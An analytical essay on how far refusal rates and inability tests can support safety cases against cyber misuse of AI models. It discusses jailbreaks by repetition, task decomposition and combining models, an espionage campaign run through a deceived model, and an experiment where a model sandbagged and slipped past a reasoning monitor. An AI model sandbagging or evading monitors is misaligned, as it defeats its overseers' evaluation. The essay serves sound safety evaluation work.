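# Refusal and inability as grounds for claiming that an AI model is safe against cyber misuse

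## What does a claim of cyber safety assert?

Large language models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, which helps both defenders and attackers of computer systems. A company that releases such a model usually argues that the release will not lead to serious attacks. The argument is often based on refusal or inability. Refusal means that the model has been trained to decline a request or answer only a safe part of it. Inability means that the model could not do serious harm even if someone removed every safeguard, where a safeguard is any measure that keeps a capable model from harmful use.

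Two recent models show the difference. An ordinary user who asks either one for an exploit (a working method of using a software flaw to gain access or control) probably won't get it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would probably fail because it lacks the skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) puts its success rate at building exploits on its own near zero. It turned flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can build exploits, but OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests and added classifiers, separate systems that check for misuse. In the tests that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of building exploits from known flaws, and broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on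 the underlying machine. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the company is blocking exploit creation for now and will open more complex work to trusted users later.

If every refusal failed, an attacker using Opus 4.6 would still have a model that hardly ever builds an exploit, while an attacker using Astra would have something close to what OpenAI's own testers had. Whoever approves Opus 4.6 on the ground of inability is therefore trusting a measurement of the model, and has to ask whether the testers drew out everything it can do. Approving Astra means trusting a forecast of how hard people will try to get past its safeguards and whether the safeguards will hold.

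Inability gives weaker assurance than it seems to, though. Opus 4.6 still succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Its inability was also narrow, because it was already good at finding flaws. Anthropic sent Firefox 112 bugs from its tests, and all of them were real. The inability also didn't last. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic reran the Firefox experiment. Carlini and colleagues report that nobody had explicitly trained it for this. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

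### Terms

Most security work is dual use, meaning that it is useful to both defenders and attackers. In a 2026 account of the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four bands: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Exploit development is in the high-risk band, even though it is ordinary work for penetration testers, who break into an organisation's systems with its permission. Anthropic distinguishes legitimate from criminal work by who is doing it and under what authority. A model can rarely check either. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that nobody can reliably infer a user's intent from the request alone. They also found that three leading models declined a request under one framing and complied under another, although the requested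 actions were identical.

Uplift is the extra harm a person can do with a model compared with the same person without it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the expected harm when people have the safeguarded model minus the expected harm when they have no model. The expected harm without a model changes as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that revealed the flaw to an attacker then would have provided a great deal of uplift, but the same output today provides none because every scanner detects the flaw.

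A campaign is a whole attack operation, from first preparation to final effect. Task decomposition means splitting such an operation into smaller requests that look acceptable one by one. A refusal rate, by contrast, describes single requests: it is the share of a fixed set of disallowed requests that a model declines. OpenAI gives a figure of 91.5% for Astra on its set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its rules forbid.)

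### Safety cases and the place of refusal in them

The standard form for claims of this kind in other industries is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system in a given use is acceptable. Safety cases come from fields such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making, and Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, notes their growing prominence in the safety policies of leading AI developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four components: an argument, the evidence, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough. Showing that the design meets a standard, or that the developer ran the best available tests, is not sufficient. A refusal rate may therefore be evidence for the claim but is never the claim itself, and someone must still supply an argument that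 leads from the rate to the outcome.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make for a model's safety into four kinds. It illustrates them with reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond.

- Inability: the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on it. The robber is an infant.
- Control: the system could not cause the harm given the restrictions that the developer has put around it. The robber is in jail.
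- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves in a way that rules it out. The robber does not steal.
- Deference: an AI adviser at least as credible as a human judge vouches for the system, an argument the authors expect to matter once systems become too complex for people to assess. The head of the security firm says that the diamond is safe.

In its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the AI Security Institute, the British government's research body on AI risk, describes inability as the argument people already make implicitly whenever they cite capability tests to show that a system is safe. The institute expects confidence in this argument to fall as test results approach the danger level, at which point the developer also has to argue from safeguards.

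Monitors count as a form of control, and a standard example in the 2024 taxonomy is a model that checks another model's inputs and outputs. Rules on who may use a model also count as control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's strategy, lists both access restrictions and monitoring as parts of a control case.

Refusal training is harder to classify. The 2024 taxonomy puts resistance to jailbreaks and obedience to the developer's rules under trustworthiness, so refusal belongs there. Shah and colleagues use the same taxonomy but put refusal training under control. In the 2025 example by Clymer and colleagues, it is one of six safeguards, along with identity checks, classifiers, account bans, cash rewards for reported jailbreaks and rapid patching. The disagreement is understandable, because refusal is a disposition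 of the model, but developers treat it as one safeguard among several and expect that someone will occasionally bypass it.

Whether refusal is classed as a trustworthiness argument or a control argument matters because the two require different proof. A trustworthiness argument needs a property of the model's behaviour that implies the bad outcome will not happen. "Declines disallowed requests" does not obviously imply that, because a person might reach the outcome through requests that no rule disallows. For a control argument, the developer has to show that a red team (testers who play the attacker) cannot reach the outcome with the best strategy it can find. Refusals may help produce that result, but it describes how the whole system performs under attack, which a refusal rate on a fixed list of requests does not.

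The 2025 example shows how refusal looks in numbers once a developer counts it as a lock. Say that an unhindered user sends Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days, and that getting those r requests past the safeguards costs a further E(r) days. Let P₀ be the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds after a given time with an unprotected model, and P₁ the same chance with the protected one. Clymer and colleagues then set

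P₁(r/Q + E(r)) = P₀(r/Q).

In this model the safeguards only delay attackers, and the safety claim depends on enough of them giving up before they reach the goal. The equation also assumes that people send the protected model the same requests, in the same order, as they would have sent the unprotected one. Task decomposition changes the requests, so it violates the assumption as written. However, the testers who estimate E(r) can send any requests they like, so a good exercise could include the time it takes to split a task. If splitting takes little time, E(r) is small even when the refusal rate is high.

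### The argument from task decomposition

The case against relying on refusal rates has three premises.

1. A model refuses or complies on the basis of what it sees in a request or conversation.
2. People can split a harmful campaign into requests that are each acceptable.
3. The safety claim is about campaigns.

Therefore refusal rates cannot carry the claim, and capability limits, monitoring or control of access must carry it.

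*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) makes an early version of this argument. It concludes from experiments that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing a malicious output. Linder and colleagues come to a similar view while trying to write better refusal rules. They call judging single prompts "necessary but not sufficient", because many small contributions can add up to a serious attack. All three premises are open to dispute, some more than others.

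OpenAI is working to weaken premise 1. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as more resistant to jailbreaks over longer stretches of work, and says that the company trained the model to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high-risk. Such refusals depend on more than the wording of one request. But they require monitoring to flag the user first, so the improvement partly supports the argument's conclusion. OpenAI can also see only what happens on its own service, whereas the misuse that Jones and colleagues studied was spread over more than one model.

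The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known case. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to target roughly thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. The attackers broke the work into tasks that looked innocent and lied to the model about who it was working for. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the work in the campaign. The company uncovered the operation by investigating suspicious activity, then banned the accounts involved.

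Refusal training did not prevent this real campaign, but the campaign is not a clean test of premise 2, because the attackers combined splitting with a lie. Some of the steps were also far from innocuous. Claude wrote exploit code and harvested passwords, which Anthropic has since put in its high-risk band and aims to block on Fable 5. The episode can reasonably be read as a failure to refuse requests that a stricter model would have refused. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a more controlled comparison, points the same way. It compared splitting with direct requests on a set of cyber questions and found that splitting gave the attacker only a modest gain, smaller than on biology questions. This result limits the premise but does not refute it, because answering questions is very different from running an operation.

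Developers also partly choose which requests count as "acceptable." A company could weaken premise 2 by refusing more, and Anthropic does something similar with its classifiers on Fable 5, which block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests as a margin of safety. The blocked requests include much of defenders' legitimate work. The argument works if some campaigns with severe effects can be split into pieces that pass as acceptable under a refusal boundary defenders could tolerate, even if other campaigns can't. Nobody in this literature has measured how many campaigns meet this condition.

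Premise 3 is less obvious than it looks, given what developers promise to prevent. Under OpenAI's policy, a model counts as Critical, the level Astra reached, if it can carry out novel attacks from end to end, or if it can develop working zero-day exploits in many well-defended systems without human help. Zero-day exploits use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know of. OpenAI accordingly says its safeguards must stop malicious users from doing either. An exploit is much smaller than an end-to-end attack, and a single conversation may contain all the work of developing one. In that case, a refusal applies directly to what OpenAI promised to prevent. However, Clymer and colleagues warn that a case built on safeguards is hard to justify where a few requests are enough for significant harm, because one lapse may be all an attacker needs.

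Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs two qualifications. First, although refusal rates can't support the claim alone, refusals may still make an attack harder and slower. Second, the conclusion's list of alternatives to refusal rates is missing one. Shah and colleagues and the 2025 example both allow a developer to accept that some misuse will get through and argue that society has become harder to hurt. For cyber attacks, that would mean using AI to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers get to them.

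## Why does a refusal rate not measure what an attacker can achieve?

A refusal rate is measured on a fixed list of requests, but an attacker can ask again after a refusal, make requests that are not on the list, and use other models. Each of these is a reason why the rate alone does not show that the model is safe.

- Repetition: the attacker sends a disallowed request many times, or in many versions, until the model complies once.
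- Splitting: the attacker sends only acceptable requests, which the test never contained, and puts the answers together.
- Other models: the attacker takes some of the pieces to a different model, which the developer neither tested nor controls.

If a model refused 100% of disallowed requests, however often people sent them and however they worded them, an attacker would gain nothing by repeating a request. But the attacker could still split a disallowed task into requests that are each acceptable, which the model would answer, or use other models, which would still answer whatever they answer now.

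A bigger test would not help with those two, for a reason given in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a forbidden answer, which is the reverse of the refusal rate. What this rate estimates depends on what counts as success, what goals attackers have and how many tries they get. More prompts make the estimate more precise, but that doesn't help if it estimates the wrong quantity. According to the paper, most jailbreak studies equate refusal with safety, an assumption that other researchers increasingly question.

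### Repeated tries

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9% to 64.1%). Attacker models wrote the prompts, under instructions to get past earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had no part in producing Astra's training data. OpenAI tested the model with its classifiers and other production safeguards switched off.

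The prompts are much harder to resist than ordinary traffic, so the remaining 8.5% does not estimate how often Astra gives harmful help in daily use. But the attacker models targeted Astra's predecessors, so someone who targets Astra may do better, and the comparison with Sol somewhat favors Astra. Astra's refusal rate was also lower on cyber than on the other four categories in the test. It refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the prompts on biology and violence.

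Suppose now that each try at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the other tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the chance of at least one success in K tries as

1 − (1 − p)^K.

For Astra, with p = 0.085 and K = 10, this comes to 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. (That this equals Sol's refusal rate is a coincidence.) The ends of the confidence interval give 44% and 71%. Against Sol, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is more than 99%. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, an attacker would need 34 tries against Astra and 6 against Sol. By this arithmetic, raising the refusal rate from 59% to 91.5% makes the attacker send only 28 more messages.

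Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not fit when requests vary in difficulty or attackers adapt. Both are common in practice, and they bias the estimate in opposite directions.

The 59% figure is too high for an attacker who keeps sending the same prompt, because some prompts are more likely to work than others and 8.5% is only the average. At one extreme, Astra might comply every time with 8.5% of the prompts and never with the rest, in which case nine more tries would add nothing. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the cases in between. It gives each request its own chance of success, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1). The share of requests that have failed on all N tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where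 α is small if many requests have almost no chance of success. The table below applies this model to Astra's average with α = 0.4, a value the paper uses in a simulation. OpenAI's figure is not enough to determine α, so the middle row is only an illustration.

| Chance of success per try | Share of prompts that succeed within 1 try | Within 10 tries | Within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every prompt | 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% |
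| Varies between prompts (α = 0.4) | 8.5% | 39% | 73% |
| Certain for some prompts, zero for the rest | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The 59% figure is correct for an attacker who draws ten different prompts at random from such a set and will accept an answer to any of them, but few attackers work this way.

Two models with the same refusal rate can differ a lot in how likely an attacker is to succeed within a hundred tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues made a model's answers more random, the average success rate of a single try barely changed, except at the highest settings, but the distribution of success chances across prompts changed greatly. Feng and colleagues found that one kind of attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded less often than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

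A developer who wants to know the risk over k tries therefore has to run each prompt many times. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that putting a measured single-try rate into the simple formula gives a biased estimate. The better method takes n answers to a prompt, with n much larger than k, counts the c successes among them, and computes

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

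where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k answers, picked at random from the n, would all be failures for the attacker.

Even if a model's measured refusal rate is 100%, an attacker who keeps trying may succeed. A developer whose model refuses all 300 test prompts can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates of failing to refuse above about 1%. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, at a 1% rate, an attacker who makes 90 independent tries has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

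The simple formula is too optimistic because attackers adapt. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that expert testers for the AI Security Institute found a single jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer agent tasks. Nearly every try may fail until an attacker finds such a jailbreak, after which nearly every try works. The protection then depends on how hard the jailbreak is to find, and time measures that better than a count of tries does. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers could still get past every system they examined, but the time they needed to find a general jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Unlike a refusal rate,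 a figure in hours can go directly into the delay E(r) in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

OpenAI addresses part of this problem with a second test, in which attackers converse with the model and change their approach in response to its answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the score reflects the worst case and cannot improve as n grows. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those used in training. This test comes much closer to supporting a safety claim than the 91.5% does, because it measures how much effort the model withstood.

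A refusal rate scores individual answers, but an attack takes more than one answer. When OpenAI had Astra attack a hardened browser in a laboratory, the model worked for 29 hours, with up to 64 subagents, before it had a working exploit. It then needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. An attacker who wanted the same from a model with safeguards would have to get past them throughout. OpenAI also reports that when its testers tried known cyber jailbreaks on Astra with its safeguards, none produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. The chance of a successful attack is therefore much lower than the 59% chance of one unsafe answer.

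How much more an attacker can achieve depends on whether they can retry each step separately. At a success rate of 8.5% per try, a step takes about 12 tries on average, if the tries are independent. Fifty disallowed steps would almost never all succeed the first time, but an attacker who repeats each step until it works needs only about 590 tries in total. In production, the attacker could well lose their account after hundreds of such tries. That protection comes from monitoring, which the refusal rate does not measure.

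### Acceptable pieces

The disallowed requests in a refusal test do not include the pieces of a well-split campaign, because the developer wants the model to comply with those requests. Adding them to the test would not help, since a model that refused them would look safer only by being less useful. GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, refused 87.5% of the cyber prompts, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

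Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, develop a theory of what one would have to measure instead. In the usual picture an attacker wants one forbidden output, and the model fails if it produces that output. Their attacker wants to learn something, and does not care whether any single answer was forbidden. The harm is the information that the attacker gains over all the answers together. Let p₀ be the attacker's confidence in the right answer to a harmful question before talking to the model, and p₁ the confidence afterwards. For a question with one right answer, the leakage is

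p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀).

An attacker whose confidence rises from 10% to 90% and one whose confidence rises from 0.1% to 0.9% both become nine times as confident. With natural logarithms, the leakage is about 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, because the second attacker still knows almost nothing. Like uplift, leakage measures only what the model adds to what the attacker already had.

Refusal training does not guarantee any limit on the expected leakage of even a single answer. If a safeguard did keep that leakage below some limit ε, Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers in separate conversations would leak at most kε in total, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. Under some conditions that term is zero, and a developer who wanted to keep the total for a hundred answers below 1 would have to keep each answer below 0.01.

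The limit on leakage also restricts what legitimate users can learn. Glukhov and colleagues treat a legitimate user's benefit as information too. They prove that this benefit can be much greater than ε only if someone who already had the harmful knowledge would still be unsure of the answer to the user's question, or if the answer makes an attacker more confident of something harmless. Neither is likely in security work, because a defender who asks whether and how a flaw can be exploited is asking almost exactly what an attacker would ask. A strict limit would make the model close to useless for that question.

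This is a sound account of why a refusal boundary can't be strict without also burdening legitimate users, but it covers only part of cyber misuse. It assumes that someone can specify the harmful questions and their answers in advance, which nobody can do for a zero-day exploit that hasn't been found yet. It also measures harm only by the knowledge an attacker gains, but a campaign also takes labour, such as writing and debugging code. The theorems don't bound how much of that labour a model can provide to attackers or defenders. They do support the general point that a developer has to judge risk over many answers. OpenAI accepts that point in its threat model for Astra, which includes individually permissible steps that add up to a harmful workflow.

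### Pieces taken to another model

Jones and colleagues found that adversaries can misuse a combination of models at much higher rates than any single model, even when each model is safe by itself. The combination works when the difficult parts of a task look harmless and the harmful parts are easy. A capable model that reliably refuses harmful requests can do the difficult parts, and a weaker model that rarely refuses can do the rest, so the attacker doesn't need to jailbreak either one.

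Jones and colleagues formally define misuse in terms of an attacker who has a set of models, with the misuse of a single model as a special case. A refusal rate describes one model in that set on one date. They point out that every newly released model creates new combinations with the existing ones. A model's contribution to misuse can therefore grow after its release, even if its developer changes nothing and a repeat of the refusal test would give the same result.

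The evidence for this argument is limited. The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. A language model wrote the programming tasks, and another judged most of the results. Each attempt produced a script, a picture or a few tweets, not a full campaign. The experiments show that combinations of models can beat single models on small tasks. Whether they can also do so on large tasks depends on whether those tasks can be divided as easily.

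### Steps that are both hard and recognisably harmful

Premise 2 of the argument from task decomposition, that people can split a campaign into acceptable requests, fails if a necessary piece is both difficult and visibly harmful. The attacker can't get that piece from a weak model, which is unable to do it, or from a capable one, which refuses, so splitting up the rest of the work doesn't help.

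Refusals do seem to limit an attacker who needs to build a new exploit for a well-defended system. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks by default and 92% with trusted access, so the default safeguards block nearly all of its ability. On a benchmark of flaws that became public between June and August 2026, Astra reached a success rate of 31.5%, GPT-6 Sol 5.5% and GPT-6 Luna zero. An attacker who had to use a model of Sol's ability instead would therefore lose most of Astra's capability at this step.

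The objection is therefore a good one for campaigns that depend on a new exploit against a hardened target, which are close to what OpenAI says it must prevent. Many other campaigns need no new exploit, because attackers can get in with stolen passwords or published flaws. Writing an exploit is also a long task, and parts of it are hard to tell from ordinary programming. The 2.4% figure covers whole tasks, so it doesn't show how often the default model would help with those parts.

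The 2.4% comes from a test of work that defenders want to do, so the safeguards that stop attackers at this step also stop most defenders, unless they have trusted access. The protection is also temporary, because it lasts only while the models that attackers can use freely are unable to do the step. Mythos Preview can build exploits, which Claude Opus 4.6 could barely do. Once a model without effective safeguards is as capable as Mythos Preview, attackers can use it for the harmful step, and refusals from the safeguarded model will no longer stop them.

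### Who does the planning

An attacker who splits a campaign into harmless-looking requests has to decide which pieces to ask for, notice when an answer is wrong and fit the results together. A model that sees only the pieces can't plan the campaign as a whole, so the attacker loses much of what sets the strongest models apart, which is their ability to take a goal and work out how to reach it. In the browser test, OpenAI barred its experts from giving Astra any ideas, and they supervised only for safety and validation. In a similar test on an operating system, Astra found unknown flaws and built a working exploit within 12 hours. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that average success on a set of long attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra. Much of the recent increase in danger comes from this ability to work independently.

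How much an attacker loses by splitting up a task depends on who or what else can plan it. The planner need not be a person, since a weak model did the splitting in some of the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The pieces can also be large, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, where the model still did most of the work.

The loss also varies between attackers. Jones and colleagues note that combining models gives nothing new to someone who can already produce the harmful result alone, unless they want to automate the work. A complete beginner would not know which pieces to ask for, so the need to plan is a real obstacle for them, but it is a modest one for an organised group with its own experts. Splitting the task is most useful to people between these extremes, and to skilled groups that want to work faster or on more targets at once.

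This obstacle will also shrink for beginners if weak models get better at planning. A developer who wants to rely on it in a safety case has to know how well the freely usable models can plan an attack, which only a test of ability can establish.

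## What must a claim of inability prove?

A test shows that a model failed certain tasks under certain conditions. A claim of inability is much broader, because it covers everything people could do with the model with every safeguard removed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the claims that must hold to get from test results to a claim of inability, using cyber attacks as its example.

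### The template, link by link

The template starts from a broad claim and works down to claims narrow enough to test. Some steps divide a claim into parts, while others replace a claim about the world with a claim about a proxy test. Each step rests on an assumption, such as that the parts cover everything or that the test resembles real attacks. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", or reasons a step might fail.

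The template's top-level objective is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk once the developer releases it. The template puts no number on "unacceptable", on the grounds that nobody can yet connect test scores to a numerical level of risk. It divides attacks into conventional ones, which experts can list from experience, and novel ones, which they can't. It offers no test for novel attacks. The developer has to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and be ready to take the model offline, so even a case built on inability includes some monitoring. Harm might still come faster than the developer can respond, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published the model for anyone to download can't withdraw it at all.

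For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining an actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In the paper's example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and the developer claims that the AI model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a higher tier of attacker. The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, because an AI model that can't help with the simplest harmful attacks probably can't help with harder ones. This shortcut fails if the developer overlooks an easy attack, which could happen because governments keep some methods secret.

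Testers can't attack real infrastructure, so they use proxy tasks. The example uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. Each set has a pass mark based on how well apprentices do with only internet search. The developer learns this by testing real people or asking experts. A developer that wants to release its model may be tempted to choose tasks the model does badly on. The separate scores may also miss what the model can do when it combines skills.

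The developer then chooses evaluation settings. In a human uplift experiment, people attempt the tasks with the model's help. In an automated evaluation, the model works as an agent, alone or with some hints. An experiment with non-experts can miss a danger that an automated evaluation would reveal, because a skilled person could build an agent around the model that does better than a non-expert conversing with it.

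Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-experts with a search engine solve 10% of the exploitation tasks and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts with the model solve 15%, that supports the claim, provided the results are similarly low on the other set of tasks and in the other settings. A score of 45% would refute it. A score of 35% would pass, but the AI Security Institute places less confidence in results near the threshold. The 40% threshold is also an estimate, and volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals.

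Finally, the developer must show that the testers drew out everything the model can do. When the threat is sophisticated attackers, the template calls for the best known methods, including tools, agent software and extra training on similar tasks. Testers should continue until further effort brings little improvement. Attackers may still know a better technique, and a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough to leave a margin for both.

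The template treats each claim as either true or false, although it suggests that probabilities might be more accurate. If a case depended on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten were true would be only about 60%. If any of them were false, the case would no longer show that the model was safe, though the model wouldn't necessarily be dangerous.

### When a refusal looks like a failure

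A claim of inability depends on low test scores, but refusal training also lowers scores, because an automatic grader marks a task as unsolved whether the model couldn't do it or refused to. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, was the strictest model in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) and gave the same one-line apology every time. Its skill can't be judged from those refusals, but it was considerable by OpenAI's own measurements.

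A biology test in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much the scoring of refusals can affect a result. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI uses a threshold of 80%, the score of a consensus of experts. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold.

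These percentages correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, which leaves 16 questions whose scoring is in doubt.

| How the 16 questions count | Score | Compared with the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As wrong | 63% | Below |
| As random guesses among four options | about 70% | Below |
| Not at all | 86% | Above |
| As right | 90% | Above |

Astra declined 16 of the 60 questions and answered 38 of the other 44 correctly. It needed 10 more correct answers to reach the threshold. It probably knew the answers to at least 10 of the questions it declined, unless they were much harder than the rest.

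SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biology skills separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores. This is fair only if those questions are about as hard as the rest. OpenAI's refusal-adjusted score doesn't depend on this assumption, because it gives the highest score the model could have reached on those questions. But it becomes less informative as refusals increase, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some of the biology tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. Better refusal training therefore makes it harder to prove inability by this method. On the three other biology tests at the same capability level, the adjustment added 4 to 15 points but didn't change any verdict.

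Cyber tests can understate a model's ability if they count refusals as failures. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 accepted only 37.6% of the requests that the benchmark classes as safe, but it succeeded at 78.1% of the ones it accepted. The older Opus 4.8 succeeded at 60.3% of the safe requests it accepted. If refusals counted as failures, Opus 5.5 would score about 29%, even though it is the more capable model.

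It can also be hard to tell which runs ended in a refusal. For the closed models in the main comparison, the provider's filters and fallback models (weaker models that answer in place of the stronger one when a request is flagged) accounted for 99.5% of recorded refusals. A tester who doesn't notice that a fallback model has taken over will count the fallback's failure against the stronger model. Astra's refusals were nearly all immediate, but Opus 4.8 used almost 250,000 tokens (fragments of text) on average before a refusal, so a tester could easily mistake some of its refusals for long, unsuccessful attempts.

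*Abliterated, but Better?* (2026), which compares cyber agents in pairs, warns that a failed command, a missing file or an early finish does not show that the model refused. If testers label such failures as refusals and then count refusals as successes, the adjusted score will be too high. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, recommends that benchmarks report explicit refusals separately from empty responses. It also points out that a better filter can improve a safety score without changing the underlying capability.

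A more direct remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. OpenAI does this for its highest biology threshold. Testers also have to turn off the filters, because they caused nearly all the refusals in *CyberDualEval*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports cyber tests with the production safeguards disabled.

A helpful-only model may be worse than the released model at some tasks. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the helpful-only version of OpenAI's Astra scored 0.35 and the released version scored 0.40. On another biology test, the helpful-only version did slightly better. A cautious developer would test both versions and use the higher score on each test.

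### Why the results remain a lower bound

OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on what a model might do. Better prompts, further training, longer runs or different agent software could reveal more capability. The refusal-adjusted score is an upper bound only in that it gives the most the refused questions could add on a particular test under particular conditions, and an attacker may have better conditions.

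Even a trivial change to a test can raise a model's score. ExploitBench awards up to 16 "flags" for progress towards a full exploit, and Opus 5 averaged 9.62. According to Anthropic, the average rose to 10.14 when the test software prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. Scores can also overstate a model's ability, but this is less of a problem for a claim of inability. For example, OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is partly due to its memory of published flaws.

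A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. When OpenAI later instructed Astra to sandbag as an experiment, the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

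The experiment doesn't show that Astra sandbags without instructions. Sandbagging would matter little for Astra's cyber rating anyway, because Astra scored high and OpenAI doesn't claim that the model is unable to do harm. It would be a more serious problem for a model that seems strong in general but scores low on cyber tests.

### A model that supplies one hard step

Task decomposition also weakens claims of inability. A model that can't run a whole campaign may still be able to do the one step that an attacker can't do by other means.

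In another example with invented numbers, a person with freely available tools attempts a five-step campaign. They have a 90% chance of success at each of the first four steps but only a 1% chance at the fifth, so the campaign succeeds about 0.7% of the time. A new model has a 50% chance at the fifth step but only a 10% chance at each of the others, so it would complete the campaign alone about once in 20,000 attempts. If the person uses the model for only the fifth step, the campaign succeeds about 33% of the time. The model would seem almost harmless if tested alone, even though it makes this person about fifty times as likely to succeed.

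A pass-or-fail score can record a near success as inability. The AI Security Institute tried an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks known as cyber ranges, and Anthropic reproduces its findings. Opus 5 never completed a range called "Doing Life", which has basic security defences, but its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model. A person who could do the last step might need no other help. The institute judged that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access, though nobody was actively defending the networks in these tests.

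The template partly addresses this problem by testing separately whether a model can find flaws and whether it can exploit them, and requiring a low score on both. Requiring both makes sense if an attacker can learn of a flaw from one model and get the exploit elsewhere. Opus 5 would have trouble meeting the requirement for finding flaws. In a test on open-source software, it caused at least a crash in 79.4% of targets, almost the same as the 80% for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger model. But it produced complete exploits for only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

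The template measures people against a baseline of internet search, but attackers now have other AI models too. A developer therefore has to measure uplift over everything else the same person could use. As with refusal rates, the result can change whenever another company releases a model.

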